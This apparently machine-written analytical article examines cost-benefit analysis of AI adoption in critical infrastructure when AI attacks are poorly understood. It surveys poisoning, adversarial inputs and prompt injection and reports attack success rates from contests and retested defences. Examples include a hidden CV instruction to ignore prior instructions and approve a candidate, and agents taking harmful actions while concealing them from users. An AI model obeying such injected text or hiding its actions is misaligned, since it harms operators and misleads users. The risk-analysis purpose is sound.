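# Cost-benefit analysis of AI adoption in critical domains when possible attacks on AI are poorly understood

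## What a cost-benefit analysis of AI adoption weighs

Cost-benefit analysis is a method of choosing between courses of action by adding up the benefits and costs of each, usually in money, and comparing the totals. Governments use it to decide on roads, vaccination programmes and safety rules, and companies use a narrower version, the business case, to decide on equipment. Organisations that run hospitals, power plants, railways, banks and armed forces now use it to decide whether to adopt artificial intelligence (AI). Most of what they weigh is familiar, such as fewer breakdowns or faster diagnoses against licence fees and staff time. They must also weigh a less familiar risk, that somebody will deliberately manipulate the AI system and cause a loss the organisation would not have faced without it. This risk is hard to put a figure on because analysts have only partial knowledge of the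 system's weaknesses, of who might want to exploit them, and even of which attacks are possible.

### The calculation

The British Treasury's *Green Book* (2026), which government departments must follow when they propose significant public spending, describes the standard procedure. Analysts state what they want to achieve and list different ways of achieving it. The list must include "business as usual", the outcome if current arrangements continue, as a benchmark for the other options. Analysts then forecast the costs and benefits of each option over its whole life, express them in money where they can, and subtract the costs from the benefits. Later amounts count for less than earlier ones. At the Treasury's standard discount rate of 3.5% a year, a benefit of £1,000 five years from now counts as £842 today. Some consequences cannot be priced, and the Treasury gives national security as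 an example. Analysts describe those in other units or in words, and the decision-maker has to weigh them alongside the total.

Analysts count an uncertain loss as its probability multiplied by the damage, which is called the expected loss. A one-in-fifty chance each year of losing $10 million therefore counts as $200,000 a year. This figure is an average, since the loss is zero in most years and the full $10 million in a bad one. The average is a sensible guide for an organisation with many similar installations, but a small utility that could not survive the bad year has reason to look at more than the average.

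The Treasury also splits the cost of a risk into impact, correction and prevention costs. Impact costs are the harm when the event happens, such as lost service, and correction costs are what it takes to put things right afterwards. Both count as damage. Prevention costs, such as extra monitoring, must be paid whether or not anyone attacks, so they count as running costs.

For a decision about AI, the whole calculation fits on one line:

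**net benefit = B − C − Σ (pᵢ × Dᵢ)**

Here B is the yearly benefit of the system compared with business as usual, and C is the yearly cost of running it. For each kind of attack i, pᵢ is the probability that it succeeds in a given year, and Dᵢ is the damage it would do. The symbol Σ means adding up the products pᵢDᵢ for every kind of attack on the list. A positive result is not enough to justify adoption, because an alternative may have a larger net benefit. For example, an AI system with a net benefit of $1 million a year is the wrong choice if ordinary sensors and a better maintenance schedule would bring $1.2 million.

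### What counts as an attack on AI

*Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, defines an AI attack as the purposeful manipulation of an AI system to make it malfunction. This definition is slightly too narrow, since some attackers would rather have the system keep running and work for them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, also includes those that extract private information from a system. An AI attack is therefore any deliberate manipulation that makes an AI system malfunction or serve the attacker.

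The simplest kind of attack manipulates the system's inputs. Most current AI systems rest on machine learning: developers run a program that extracts statistical patterns from thousands of pictures of stop signs, for example, instead of writing rules for recognising one. Small changes to an input can make those patterns unreliable. In Comiter's example, a few pieces of tape on a stop sign, which a human driver would ignore, lead a self-driving car's software to classify it as a green light. The example is stylised, but Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which altered stop signs were misread as speed limit signs.

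Other attackers tamper with the training data, which security researchers call poisoning. Comiter imagines a door with a face-recognition lock that should admit Alice and keep out Bob. Before the developers train the system, an attacker swaps some of the pictures labelled "Alice" for pictures of Bob. The trained system then opens the door to Bob, even though its code has no faults.

Prompt injection is the newest of the main kinds of attack and affects language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI assistants. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. Some writers, including Vassilev and colleagues, also use the term for instructions that a user types directly to the model. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who uses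 a language model to score job applications. A candidate adds hidden text to a CV, instructing the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If this works, the candidate has taken over a small part of the recruiter's system by submitting a document. Many public bodies now use language models. *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*, published by Help Net Security, cites a 2025 survey of 51 chief information officers of US states and territories, in which 82% said their employees used generative AI in daily work, up from 53% a year earlier.

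None of these examples requires the attacker to break into a computer in the ordinary sense. The person with the tape, for example, never touches the car. CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, says more generally that attackers can exploit some weaknesses in machine learning with little or no access to the victim's network.

### Why a patch is often not available

A vendor can usually fix an ordinary software bug by correcting the code, and customers who install the patch are rid of that weakness. The NCSC post explains why language models differ by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack that looks similar. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web page field meant only for data, such as a name, and the database carries out the command. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending commands and data to the database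 separately, so that nothing in the data field can count as a command. A language model, however, receives the developer's instructions and the untrusted document as one stream of text and predicts what text comes next. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and that a system's owner should treat what is left as a permanent risk to manage.

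Comiter similarly argues that training can never cover every manipulated input, because any set of training pictures is finite while the ways of altering a stop sign are endless. Vassilev and colleagues add that most defences against AI attacks are empirical. Developers adopt them because they seem to work, without the mathematical proofs that back much of modern cryptography, and a new attack may defeat them.

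The contrast with ordinary software is still easy to overstate. Vendors can close particular routes of attack on AI systems. In July 2025 an update to Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant, introduced a prompt that instructed it to delete files and shut down servers; according to Help Net Security, Amazon's cloud division issued a patch two days later. The patch dealt with that prompt but did not change how language models handle text. Ordinary software can also stay vulnerable long after a fix exists. SQL injection dates from the 1990s and peaked only around 2010, after many sites had gone without the fix.

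A vulnerability that a vendor can patch adds an expected loss until the patch is in place, and almost none afterward. If nobody can patch it, the analysis has to include an expected loss for every year the system runs, which the operator can reduce but not eliminate.

### Threat, vulnerability and damage

The probability p in the formula combines the likelihood that someone attempts an attack with the likelihood that the attempt succeeds. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) separates the two in its *Risk Lexicon* (2010). A threat here is an actor with both the intention and the capability to attack. Someone who would like to sabotage a power station but has no means of doing so is an adversary but not yet a threat. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets an attack succeed. DHS analysts commonly measure vulnerability as the likelihood that an attempted attack succeeds, according to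 a DHS passage reproduced in the IADC Lexicon's *Vulnerability (degree)*. The damage is the harm that a successful attack causes.

Assuming at most one attempt a year, the expected loss from one kind of attack is a product of three numbers:

**expected loss = (probability of an attempt) × (probability that the attempt succeeds) × (damage)**

A worked example from DHS shows how an analyst might estimate the probability that an attempted attack succeeds. Staff fail to stop 10% of attempts, and security equipment fails to stop 30% of those the staff miss. An attempt therefore succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%. Suppose also that the chance of an attempt in any year is 20% and that a successful attack would cost $10 million (these two figures are not from DHS). The expected loss is then 0.2 × 0.03 × $10 million, or $60,000 a year.

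It is useful to estimate the probability of an attempted attack, the probability that it succeeds, and the resulting damage separately, because the evidence for each comes from different sources. Engineers can test a vulnerability by attacking their own system, but this doesn't show whether anyone outside wants to attack it. If half of all attempts succeed in a laboratory, the yearly probability of a successful attack could still be tiny or close to one, depending on how many attempts are made. Intelligence services and police know more about intentions, and the people who run the plant can estimate the damage. Protective measures also affect different numbers. The prospect of prosecution may deter an attempt, a filter may make it fail, and a spare generator limits the harm if it succeeds.

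Critical domains differ from others in how much damage a failure can cause. DHS defines criticality as importance to a mission or function, or to continuity of operations. A critical domain is an activity whose failure endangers lives, essential services or national security, such as running a dam, treating wastewater or directing traffic. Criticality depends on the activity, not the technology. The same language model, with the same weaknesses, can summarise reports for a marketing agency and for a power grid's control room, but a false summary could contribute to a blackout only in the control room. DHS analysts usually count human, economic, mission and psychological consequences, and in a critical domain all four can be large at once. The benefits also tend to be larger. Preventing a power cut at a hospital is worth more than preventing one at a warehouse, so criticality alone does not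 determine whether to adopt a system.

### The generator example

A fictional business case in government guidance shows what such an analysis can look like and where it can leave out attacks. The case appears in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from six other countries published in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. In the case, an operator whose industrial generator breaks down too often wants an AI system that detects likely failures 30 days ahead. The operator's targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs, and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness, a standard measure of how productively a machine runs.

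Under "Risk", the agencies list only the possibility that the operator might replace equipment too early if the AI performs badly. This is a malfunction with a fairly low cost, and the entry does not cover someone deliberately making the generator fail. The agencies do address security further down the same page, where they require the operator to protect the collected data in transit and in storage and to log any access or change. Elsewhere in the guidance, they list manipulation of AI models and data among the risks. But this short illustration does not estimate the loss if protection fails, so an operator who copied its format would have no attack loss to subtract.

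Adding dollar amounts to the case shows the effect of that subtraction. **All the dollar figures below are invented**, as are the two versions of the system. Suppose that downtime costs the operator $4 million a year and maintenance costs $2 million. Meeting the first target saves 25% of downtime costs, or $1 million a year. Meeting the second saves 15% of maintenance costs, or $0.3 million. The third target, equipment effectiveness, gets no separate value because it already includes time in operation, and counting it would count the same gain twice. The benefits total $1.3 million a year. Running the system costs $0.5 million a year, and the example assumes no purchase price for simplicity. That leaves $0.8 million a year before any attack losses.

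This is the full version, in which the AI can shut down or run the generator without waiting for a person. An attacker who gains control of the AI can therefore do the same, and a successful attack costs $40 million. In the limited version, the AI only advises an engineer, who decides what to do. (In their advice on monitoring, the agencies describe a similar arrangement, in which a maintenance system can read plant data and make recommendations.) The limited version brings in less, $0.4 million a year after running costs. A successful attack on it costs at most $2 million, because bad advice still has to get past the engineer.

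| | Full version | Limited version |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the AI | Can shut down or run the generator | Advises an engineer |
| Net benefit per year before attack losses | $0.8m | $0.4m |
| Damage from a successful attack | $40m | At most $2m |
| Net benefit per year, with p the yearly probability of a successful attack | $0.8m − $40m × p | At least $0.4m − $2m × p |

The probability p can differ between the two versions, but the arithmetic is simpler if it is the same. With p at one in a thousand, the full version is worth $760,000 a year and the limited version about $398,000, so the operator should hand over control. With p at one in twenty, the full version loses $1.2 million a year, while the limited version still earns $300,000. Each version's savings, running costs and damage are the same at both values of p.

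## Why unknown attacks can invalidate the analysis

In the generator example, the better choice depends on p, the yearly probability of a successful attack. The two values compared there, one in a thousand and one in twenty, are arbitrary. An operator with no evidence for either cannot tell from the table which version to buy. Marcus Comiter concluded more broadly in his 2019 Belfer Center report that without a proper understanding of the threats to an AI system, "proper cost-benefit analyses cannot be conducted".

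The sentence comes from a recommendation about education. Comiter wanted the US Federal Trade Commission and the Departments of Defense and Justice to warn companies, the armed forces and the police that AI attacks exist. He feared that leaders who overestimated AI would replace people with algorithms too early, to cut operating costs or simply to "modernize". Education could fix part of the ignorance he had in mind, since researchers in 2019 knew about attacks that company leaders did not. He also asked organisations to assess how easy each planned system would be to attack and what damage could follow, which would be pointless if the analysis were always impossible. His claim is harder to answer when experts do not know about the possible attacks either.

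### The argument in three premises

Comiter does not set the argument out step by step, but it needs three premises:

1. A sound cost-benefit analysis takes account of every material cost, meaning every cost large enough to change the decision.
2. In critical domains, losses from AI attacks are material.
3. Nobody can estimate those losses without knowing the system's weaknesses, who might attack it, and what damage they could do.

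The premise about material costs is nearly true by definition, but an analysis can take account of a cost without pricing it. Analysts could describe attack losses in words, as the *Green Book* allows for national security. This works well when the unpriced item is unlikely to change the conclusion. If it could turn a net gain into a net loss, the decision depends mostly on the decision-maker's judgement about that item and little on the priced items.

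Even in a critical domain, whether attack losses are material depends on the figures. The two versions of the generator system are equally good when 0.8 − 40p = 0.4 − 2p, which gives a p of about 1.05%. An operator with good reason to think p is far below 1% can buy the full version without a more precise estimate. More damage lowers that threshold. If a successful attack on the full version cost $400 million instead of $40 million, the threshold would be about 0.1%, and showing that a probability is below 0.1% takes much stronger evidence than showing it is below 1%. So the premise tends to hold in critical domains, but there are exceptions.

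Most of the evidence concerns the premise about estimation. To estimate a yearly rate of successful attacks from experience, an analyst would divide the number of successful attacks by the number of systems in use and the years they had run. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), a summary of a July 2022 expert workshop, explains why the counts of attacks and systems are unavailable. Most information about weaknesses came from academic research, security companies and firms' own red teams (staff who attack their employer's systems to test them). Nobody kept a standard record of which organisations used which models and datasets, so nobody knew how many vulnerable systems there were. Detecting an attack can take machine learning expertise that ordinary security teams lack, and a firm that does detect one may have little incentive to disclose it.

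It is not even clear what to count as an attack. Musser and colleagues give the example of wearing sunglasses, which make a face harder for software to recognise. Participants at a later CSET workshop on critical infrastructure wanted clarity on what constitutes an AI incident, and found that AI had no equivalent of the established channels for sharing information about cyberattacks. More incidents have become public since 2022, including the Amazon Q prompt of 2025, but known cases alone do not show how often incidents occur.

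Better reporting would not entirely solve this. Comiter notes that operators may be unable to tell whether a model is under attack or just performing badly. He also expects that a military adversary might save a working attack for a moment of extreme importance, to avoid revealing it. Several years without a known attack are therefore weak evidence that p is low.

Still, the premise is too strong as worded. Plant engineers can estimate the cost of losing the generator without knowing how an attacker would cause the loss. A decision may also require only assurance that p is below some threshold, such as 1%, rather than an estimate of p.

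### Known probabilities, ambiguity and unlisted attacks

People call an attack "unknown" in quite different situations. The economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) uses "risk" for chances that can be measured and "uncertainty" for cases where there is no valid basis for grouping similar instances and counting them. Knight's example of a risk is champagne bottles bursting in the cellar. A nearly constant proportion of them burst, so the producer can treat the breakage as an ordinary cost. Card fraud at a large bank is fairly close to a risk in this sense, because the bank sees many similar attempts every month. An attack on the generator's AI falls under uncertainty, because the operator has never seen one.

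Daniel Ellsberg showed in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) that people treat known and unknown probabilities differently. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Many people prefer to bet on the 50–50 urn, whether they are betting on red or on black. No single probability explains both choices. If the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn is below one half, the chance of drawing black must be above one half, so people should prefer the unknown urn when betting on black. Ellsberg questioned people informally rather than in a controlled experiment, but later experiments have reproduced the pattern many times.

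Ambiguity here means knowing what could happen but not how probable it is. The generator operator faces ambiguity if it knows that someone could feed the AI false sensor readings but can only narrow the probability to between 0.1% and 5%. Economists disagree about whether a rational person should settle on one number anyway. Leonard Savage, whose axioms Ellsberg was attacking, held that consistent choices require one. Ellsberg replied that many of the people he asked, including some who knew the axioms well, kept their choices after thinking them over. The cost-benefit formula gives the same result whether a p of 2% is based on years of records or picked from the middle of a wide range.

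In both of these situations, the analyst has a complete list of what could happen. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø's *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013) instead models a decision-maker whose list grows. When a new possibility is added, their rule lowers the probabilities of the old ones by the same proportion, so their relative likelihoods stay the same.

Suppose the operator has listed two attacks on the full version, false sensor readings at 0.6% a year and tampered training data at 0.3%. The expected loss is 0.9% of $40 million, or $360,000, which leaves the full version worth $440,000 a year, more than the limited one. The operator then learns about prompt injection and assigns it a probability of 2% a year. The older probabilities shrink slightly, to 0.588% and 0.294%, and keep their two-to-one ratio. The total probability rises to about 2.9%, and the full version loses about $350,000 a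 year.

The operator can use Karni and Vierø's rule only after the discovery, and only to adjust the old entries, not to choose a number for the new one. Their *Awareness of Unawareness* (2017) extends the theory to people who expect to discover things they cannot yet imagine, and who attach a probability and a value to doing so. The operator could therefore add a line to the analysis for "attacks we have not thought of". This is more honest than leaving the line out, but the operator would have no evidence for its figures, which would cover all unlisted attacks together without giving any particular one a probability.

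### Was prompt injection on the list in 2019?

In 2019, Comiter listed two kinds of attack, input attacks and poisoning attacks. The programmer Simon Willison didn't name prompt injection until September 2022, but it fits Comiter's definition of an input attack. A job applicant who uses a doctored CV to inject a prompt, for example, is manipulating an input to change the output. Comiter also included files and documents among the things attackers could alter.

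However, an analyst working from Comiter's account would probably have underestimated both the probability and the damage. Comiter attributed input attacks to the brittleness of the patterns a system has learned, as with the taped stop sign. To judge how easy an attack would be, he advised checking such things as whether the training data was public, because an attacker with similar data can build a copy of the model and practise on it. He recognized that attackers who know nothing about the system could proceed by trial and error, but treated this as the hardest form of attack. Prompt injection requires no copy of the model or training data, because the attacker writes in ordinary language.

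The damage also depends on the system. A fooled classifier returns a wrong label, but a language model that can send emails or change settings may carry out the attacker's instruction, using whatever permissions its owner has given it.

The 2019 list included the heading, but an analyst could not have derived a usable pᵢ or Dᵢ from the text under it. That is hardly Comiter's fault, as few organisations then ran language models that read outside documents and acted on them. The list of attacks grew because the systems changed, and the same could happen to the generator operator after a software update, if the new version starts reading suppliers' maintenance reports.

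This also limits how much a broad category can help. "Input attack" covers almost anything people may invent, so nobody can estimate its probability meaningfully. An analyst who had estimated it from research on road signs would have had a list of attacks that looked complete, but the estimate would not have applied to language models.

### Three ways of filling the gap

When an analyst does not know p, the easiest course is to leave attack losses out, as the business case from CISA and its partners does. This has the same effect as setting p to zero, and it would lead the generator operator to buy the full version. It makes any AI system look better than it is, and it favours the version with the most power over the plant, because that version has the largest omitted damage. The bias can run the other way only if the AI replaces something more vulnerable and the analyst has left out attacks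 on that too.

Inventing a number looks more responsible, but the direction of the error then depends on who chooses it. A manager who wants the project may choose 0.1%, which favours the full version. A cautious security officer may choose 10% to be safe. At 10%, the full version loses $3.2 million a year and the limited version earns only $200,000.

Even an honest analyst can go wrong by entering the most likely value of p. Suppose the analyst is 90% sure that p is 0.1% but sees a 10% chance that it is 20%, because attackers may already have a method that works. The most likely value is 0.1%, but the expected loss depends on the average, which is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.09%. At that probability, the full version loses $36,000 a year. When p is probably small but might be large, as with many AI attacks, using the most likely value understates the expected loss and biases the analysis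 towards adoption.

The remaining option is to rate the risk without numbers. Many organisations rate likelihood and impact as low, medium or high, then use a grid to turn those ratings into a green, amber or red score. If the operator's "low" band runs from 0.1% to 5% a year, an attack on the full version gets the same colour whether the expected loss is $40,000 or $2 million, although the full version is an excellent purchase at the bottom of that band and a bad one at the top. Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such grids can even rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

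A colour rating can also bias the analysis in either direction, because boards can't subtract it from $800,000 and have to decide for themselves how much it counts. Some will treat it as a formality and approve the project, which is equivalent to entering zero for the risk. Others will treat red as a veto, whatever the benefits. The rating doesn't show whether the person who chose it had evidence about likelihood or picked the middle box because they had none.

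### Seventeen official assessments

A US audit shows how often federal agencies left likelihood out of their AI risk assessments. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the agencies that oversee critical infrastructure to assess the risks of using AI in their sectors. Nine agencies submitted 17 assessments, covering all 16 official sectors, such as energy and water, and one subsector. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed all 17 in *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2024). Its staff selected six risk-assessment activities from existing federal guidance, checked the selection with experts inside and outside the office, and rated whether each assessment addressed each activity fully, partially or not at all.

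| Activity | Fully addressed | Remaining assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 partially |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | None |
| Identify potential risks, including likelihood and impact | 0 | 16 partially, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | 17 partially or not at all |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | 1 not at all |
| Match those measures to risks | 0 | 7 partially, 10 not at all |

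Most assessments described threats, vulnerabilities and possible impacts. Only one gave the likelihood that a threat would exploit a weakness, and none measured both the probability of an event and the magnitude of the harm, so no agency could calculate an expected loss. Sixteen of the 17 listed protective measures, but without a level of risk to show which to fund first. According to DHS, the agencies also identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI in the same assessments. An operator relying on these documents would have found many benefits to count but almost no data for estimating the expected losses.

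The audit's numbers are weaker evidence for Comiter's claim than they appear. The agencies had 90 days, and most followed a DHS template that did not ask for likelihood, which may be why they left it out. The assessments also covered ordinary design failures and attacks carried out with AI, not only attacks on AI systems. However, CISA officials told GAO that there was little historical data to draw on and that this might continue. DHS and CISA revised their guidance during 2024, and the August template did ask for percentages or rankings. GAO found that it still did not fully cover likelihood, and CISA officials said the same of a DHS framework issued in November. DHS and CISA probably found likelihood hard to assess, since they kept revising their guidance without fully covering it.

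DHS accepted GAO's recommendation to fill the gap and expected to finish new guidance by 31 March 2025, but did not. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, as the law firm Wiley reported in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), days before the second round of assessments was due. In March he signed Executive Order 14239, which called on state and local governments to take more responsibility for preparedness. DHS told GAO that this order had paused the national policy on infrastructure security for a review, and that agencies could not develop sector risk assessments until the review ended. In July 2026 the recommendation was still open, with an estimated completion date of 31 March 2027.

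The policy documents that should follow from the March 2025 order were not available a year later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). CISA has lost about a third of its staff. It has also stopped performing six kinds of free security assessment for infrastructure operators, Cybersecurity Dive reported, though these covered general cybersecurity, not AI specifically. In October 2026 CISA published a strategy under which it will help the White House build a National Risk Register to identify and quantify infrastructure risks, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*. The register could eventually produce figures, but until something like it exists and covers AI attacks, American operators have to find their own values for p.

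### When the worst attack only removes the benefit

Comiter gives a good counterexample to his own claim. He considers a social network that uses AI to filter extremist content. Attackers can fool the filter, but at worst they make it useless, which he calls no worse than never having deployed it. Few alternatives can handle the volume of content. He concludes that AI suits this task even though it is vulnerable to attack.

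The network needs only a rough idea of p, the probability of a successful attack, to decide whether to use the filter. Suppose the filter brings a yearly benefit B and costs C to run, and a successful attack wipes out the year's benefit but does no other harm. The net benefit is then (1 − p)B − C, which is positive as long as p is below 1 − C/B. If C is a tenth of B, the filter is worth having unless p exceeds 90%. A successful attack does leave the network worse off than having no filter, but only by the running cost C.

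The argument assumes that an attack only switches the filter off. In the same report, Comiter describes attackers who repeatedly trigger false alarms in a security system until its owner shuts it down. Someone could similarly make a content filter remove legitimate posts that a network with no filter would have left up, such as evacuation notices during a flood.

A filter also changes the organisation that uses it. Comiter cites Facebook's response to video of the 2019 mass shooting in New Zealand. Facebook's algorithms automatically removed 1.2 million of 1.5 million known uploads, and the company needed other methods to remove the remaining 300,000. If an attack had disabled the algorithms, the company would have had to handle five times as many videos by those other methods. A network that had never had a filter might have employed more moderators. Comiter also warns that attacks on filters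 are likely to go unnoticed, in which case nobody would know to bring in moderators.

The filter should therefore be compared with the arrangements the network would have had without AI, including its human reviewers. An attacked filter can leave the network worse off than those arrangements would. Comiter's conclusion about filters can still be right if the network keeps enough reviewers, checks the filter's work by hand, as he recommends, and prevents the filter from removing important material unchecked. The full generator system clearly fails the same test, because an attacker who controls it can damage the generator in a way that would not have been possible if the operator had kept its old maintenance schedule.

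### Old systems have unknown weaknesses too

Defenders of AI can fairly object that no organisation knows all the weaknesses of its existing computers. Musser and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary software already contains many easily exploited vulnerabilities, but add that this should not distract anyone from dealing with those that AI introduces. A hospital is biased against AI if it demands a probability of attack for an AI scheduling system but never demanded one for the software that the system replaces.

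What the analysis needs is the difference between the two expected losses:

**net benefit of switching = B − C − (expected attack loss with AI − expected attack loss without it)**

If the losses are equal, they cancel and the hospital can ignore both, but there is no general reason to expect them to be equal. An AI system that replaces old software removes the old weaknesses, while one that runs on top of it leaves them in place and adds its own. The generator system adds to the plant's existing controls rather than replacing them, so the operator faces attacks on the AI in addition to the threats it already faced.

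Attacks on AI are also less well understood than attacks on ordinary software. Security specialists have public catalogues of known flaws in ordinary software and a standard method of scoring their severity. Participants in the 2022 workshop thought these tools could be extended to many AI vulnerabilities, but that work was at an early stage. Familiarity can be a reason to keep an old system. Comiter noted in 2019 that part of the US nuclear control system still ran on technology from the 1970s because the vulnerabilities of newer computers posed too great a risk for that use.

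### What a range can settle

An analyst who cannot estimate p may still be able to bound it. Suppose the earlier range of 0.1% to 5% applies to both versions of the generator system. The full version earns more than the limited one at 0.1% but loses money at 5%, while the limited version earns at least $300,000 a year across the whole range. The operator therefore knows that the limited version is better than business as usual, but not which version is better. Choosing between them requires either a narrower range or a rule for deciding under ambiguity. Comiter's claim holds for the choice between the two versions, but not for the decision whether to adopt the limited one.

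The limits themselves need justification. An operator who derived the 5% ceiling from tests of known attacks cannot rely on it against an unlisted attack. The $2 million ceiling on damage from the limited version is more reliable if it is based on what the AI can physically do. If the software has no connection to the generator's controls, even an attacker with a new method can only make it give the engineer bad advice.

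## How easily AI systems can be attacked, and what tests leave out

In the generator example, p ranges from 0.1% to 5%. Attacking the system and counting the successes can narrow this range, but it measures only the probability that an attempt succeeds, which is one part of p. The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks in a test that achieve their goal. Rates published in 2025 and 2026 run from zero to above 90%, in some cases for the same model. An operator who uses a published rate needs to know who carried out the attacks, how many tries they had and what counted as a success.

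### Public competitions

Some of the best evidence comes from competitions in which members of the public attack AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them do things like send emails or change files. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks that participants typed to the agent directly. (These averages must be calculated differently from the totals, which give an overall success rate of only 3.4%.) An outsider who cannot log in to the generator operator's systems could still attempt a hidden attack by sending it a maintenance report.

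*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest that tested only hidden attacks. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary task, in settings that included healthcare and finance, and let the participant write part of an email, file or web page that the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action without revealing it in its reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

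Because of the secrecy condition, those rates understate how often an operator would be harmed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time and concealed it in roughly half of those cases, but shutting down a generator causes a loss whether or not the agent reports it. The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. The contest's 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the attacks that participants chose to submit for judging. Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but participants still found at least one successful attack in 13 of 37 scenarios.

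Other features of the contest made attacks easier than they would be in practice. Participants could read the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-message attacks. They also found that successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

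Attacks succeeded far more often in one medical test. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee et al., 2025) simulated conversations between patients and three commercial models, and injected instructions to recommend unsuitable treatments. The attack succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations (94%). The rate was 92% in the most dangerous scenarios, such as recommending thalidomide during pregnancy. The models in the main experiment were small and are now out of date, so the result applies more to cheap medical chatbots than to the best current systems.

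### Retests of published defences

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it against a fixed collection of known attacks. For *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one, using automated search and a contest with more than 500 human participants. In the original tests of most of these defences, attacks had success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

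Two of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection by making the user's real request more prominent. In the researchers' tests, a standard set of attacks had success rates as low as 1%. Their automated search then raised the rate above 95% for both defences, and human participants found 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues had reached a similar result earlier in 2025, when they retested eight defences against hidden instructions and got past each one more than half the time.

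These retests show that the original scores were misleading, but they do not show what an ordinary criminal would achieve. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and in some tests full access to the model's internals, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not what resources an attacker would need. A utility facing a hostile state should take the 90% figure seriously, but the figure is probably much too high for a utility worried about opportunists.

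Testing habits have been slow to change. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) still describes adaptive testing of defences for web-browsing agents as limited in scope. The developers of one such defence had tried a single fixed instruction aimed at it.

### Rates for recent models

Developers report their own tests in a system card published with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the September predecessor of its current Fable 5.2, gives unusually detailed figures for prompt injection. One test uses 1,804 attacks that the security company Gray Swan selected from its public competitions. Against Fable 5.1, attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 1.0% with 15 attempts. Against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, they succeeded 9.2% of the time within 15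 attempts, and against most others between 24% and 53%.

Even on this test, a model's score depends on the edition. In July, Anthropic reported that attackers with 15 attempts beat its Opus 5 model 2.0% of the time, a figure quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). By September the figure was 4.8%, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and begun testing the model with its standard safety filters on.

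A stronger attacker made a much larger difference. Gray Swan has an automated attacker for testing coding agents. It improves with practice and gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The company then trained a second version for longer, on a wider variety of attacks. Anthropic published the results for both.

| Model (with extended reasoning on) | First attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with injection filters |
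|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

A buyer who relied on the first attacker's results would have thought Opus 5 safer than Fable 5.1, but the stronger attacker reversed that order. Anthropic calls the stronger test highly permissive because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios it used for scoring. Real attackers seldom can practice on the exact target. Still, Opus 5 was the same model in both tests, so its results differed because the attacker changed.

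The name of the model can also mislead a buyer. When Anthropic's safety filters flag a request as risky, they pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Every success of the stronger attacker against "Fable 5.1" came from an answer by Opus 4.8. The operator is therefore exposed to the weaknesses of any model that answers its requests, including substitutes it may not know about.

Attack success rates also vary with what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported from Opus 4.6's model card that attackers failed in all 200 attempts against the model in a restricted coding environment. When the same model controlled a computer through its screen, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

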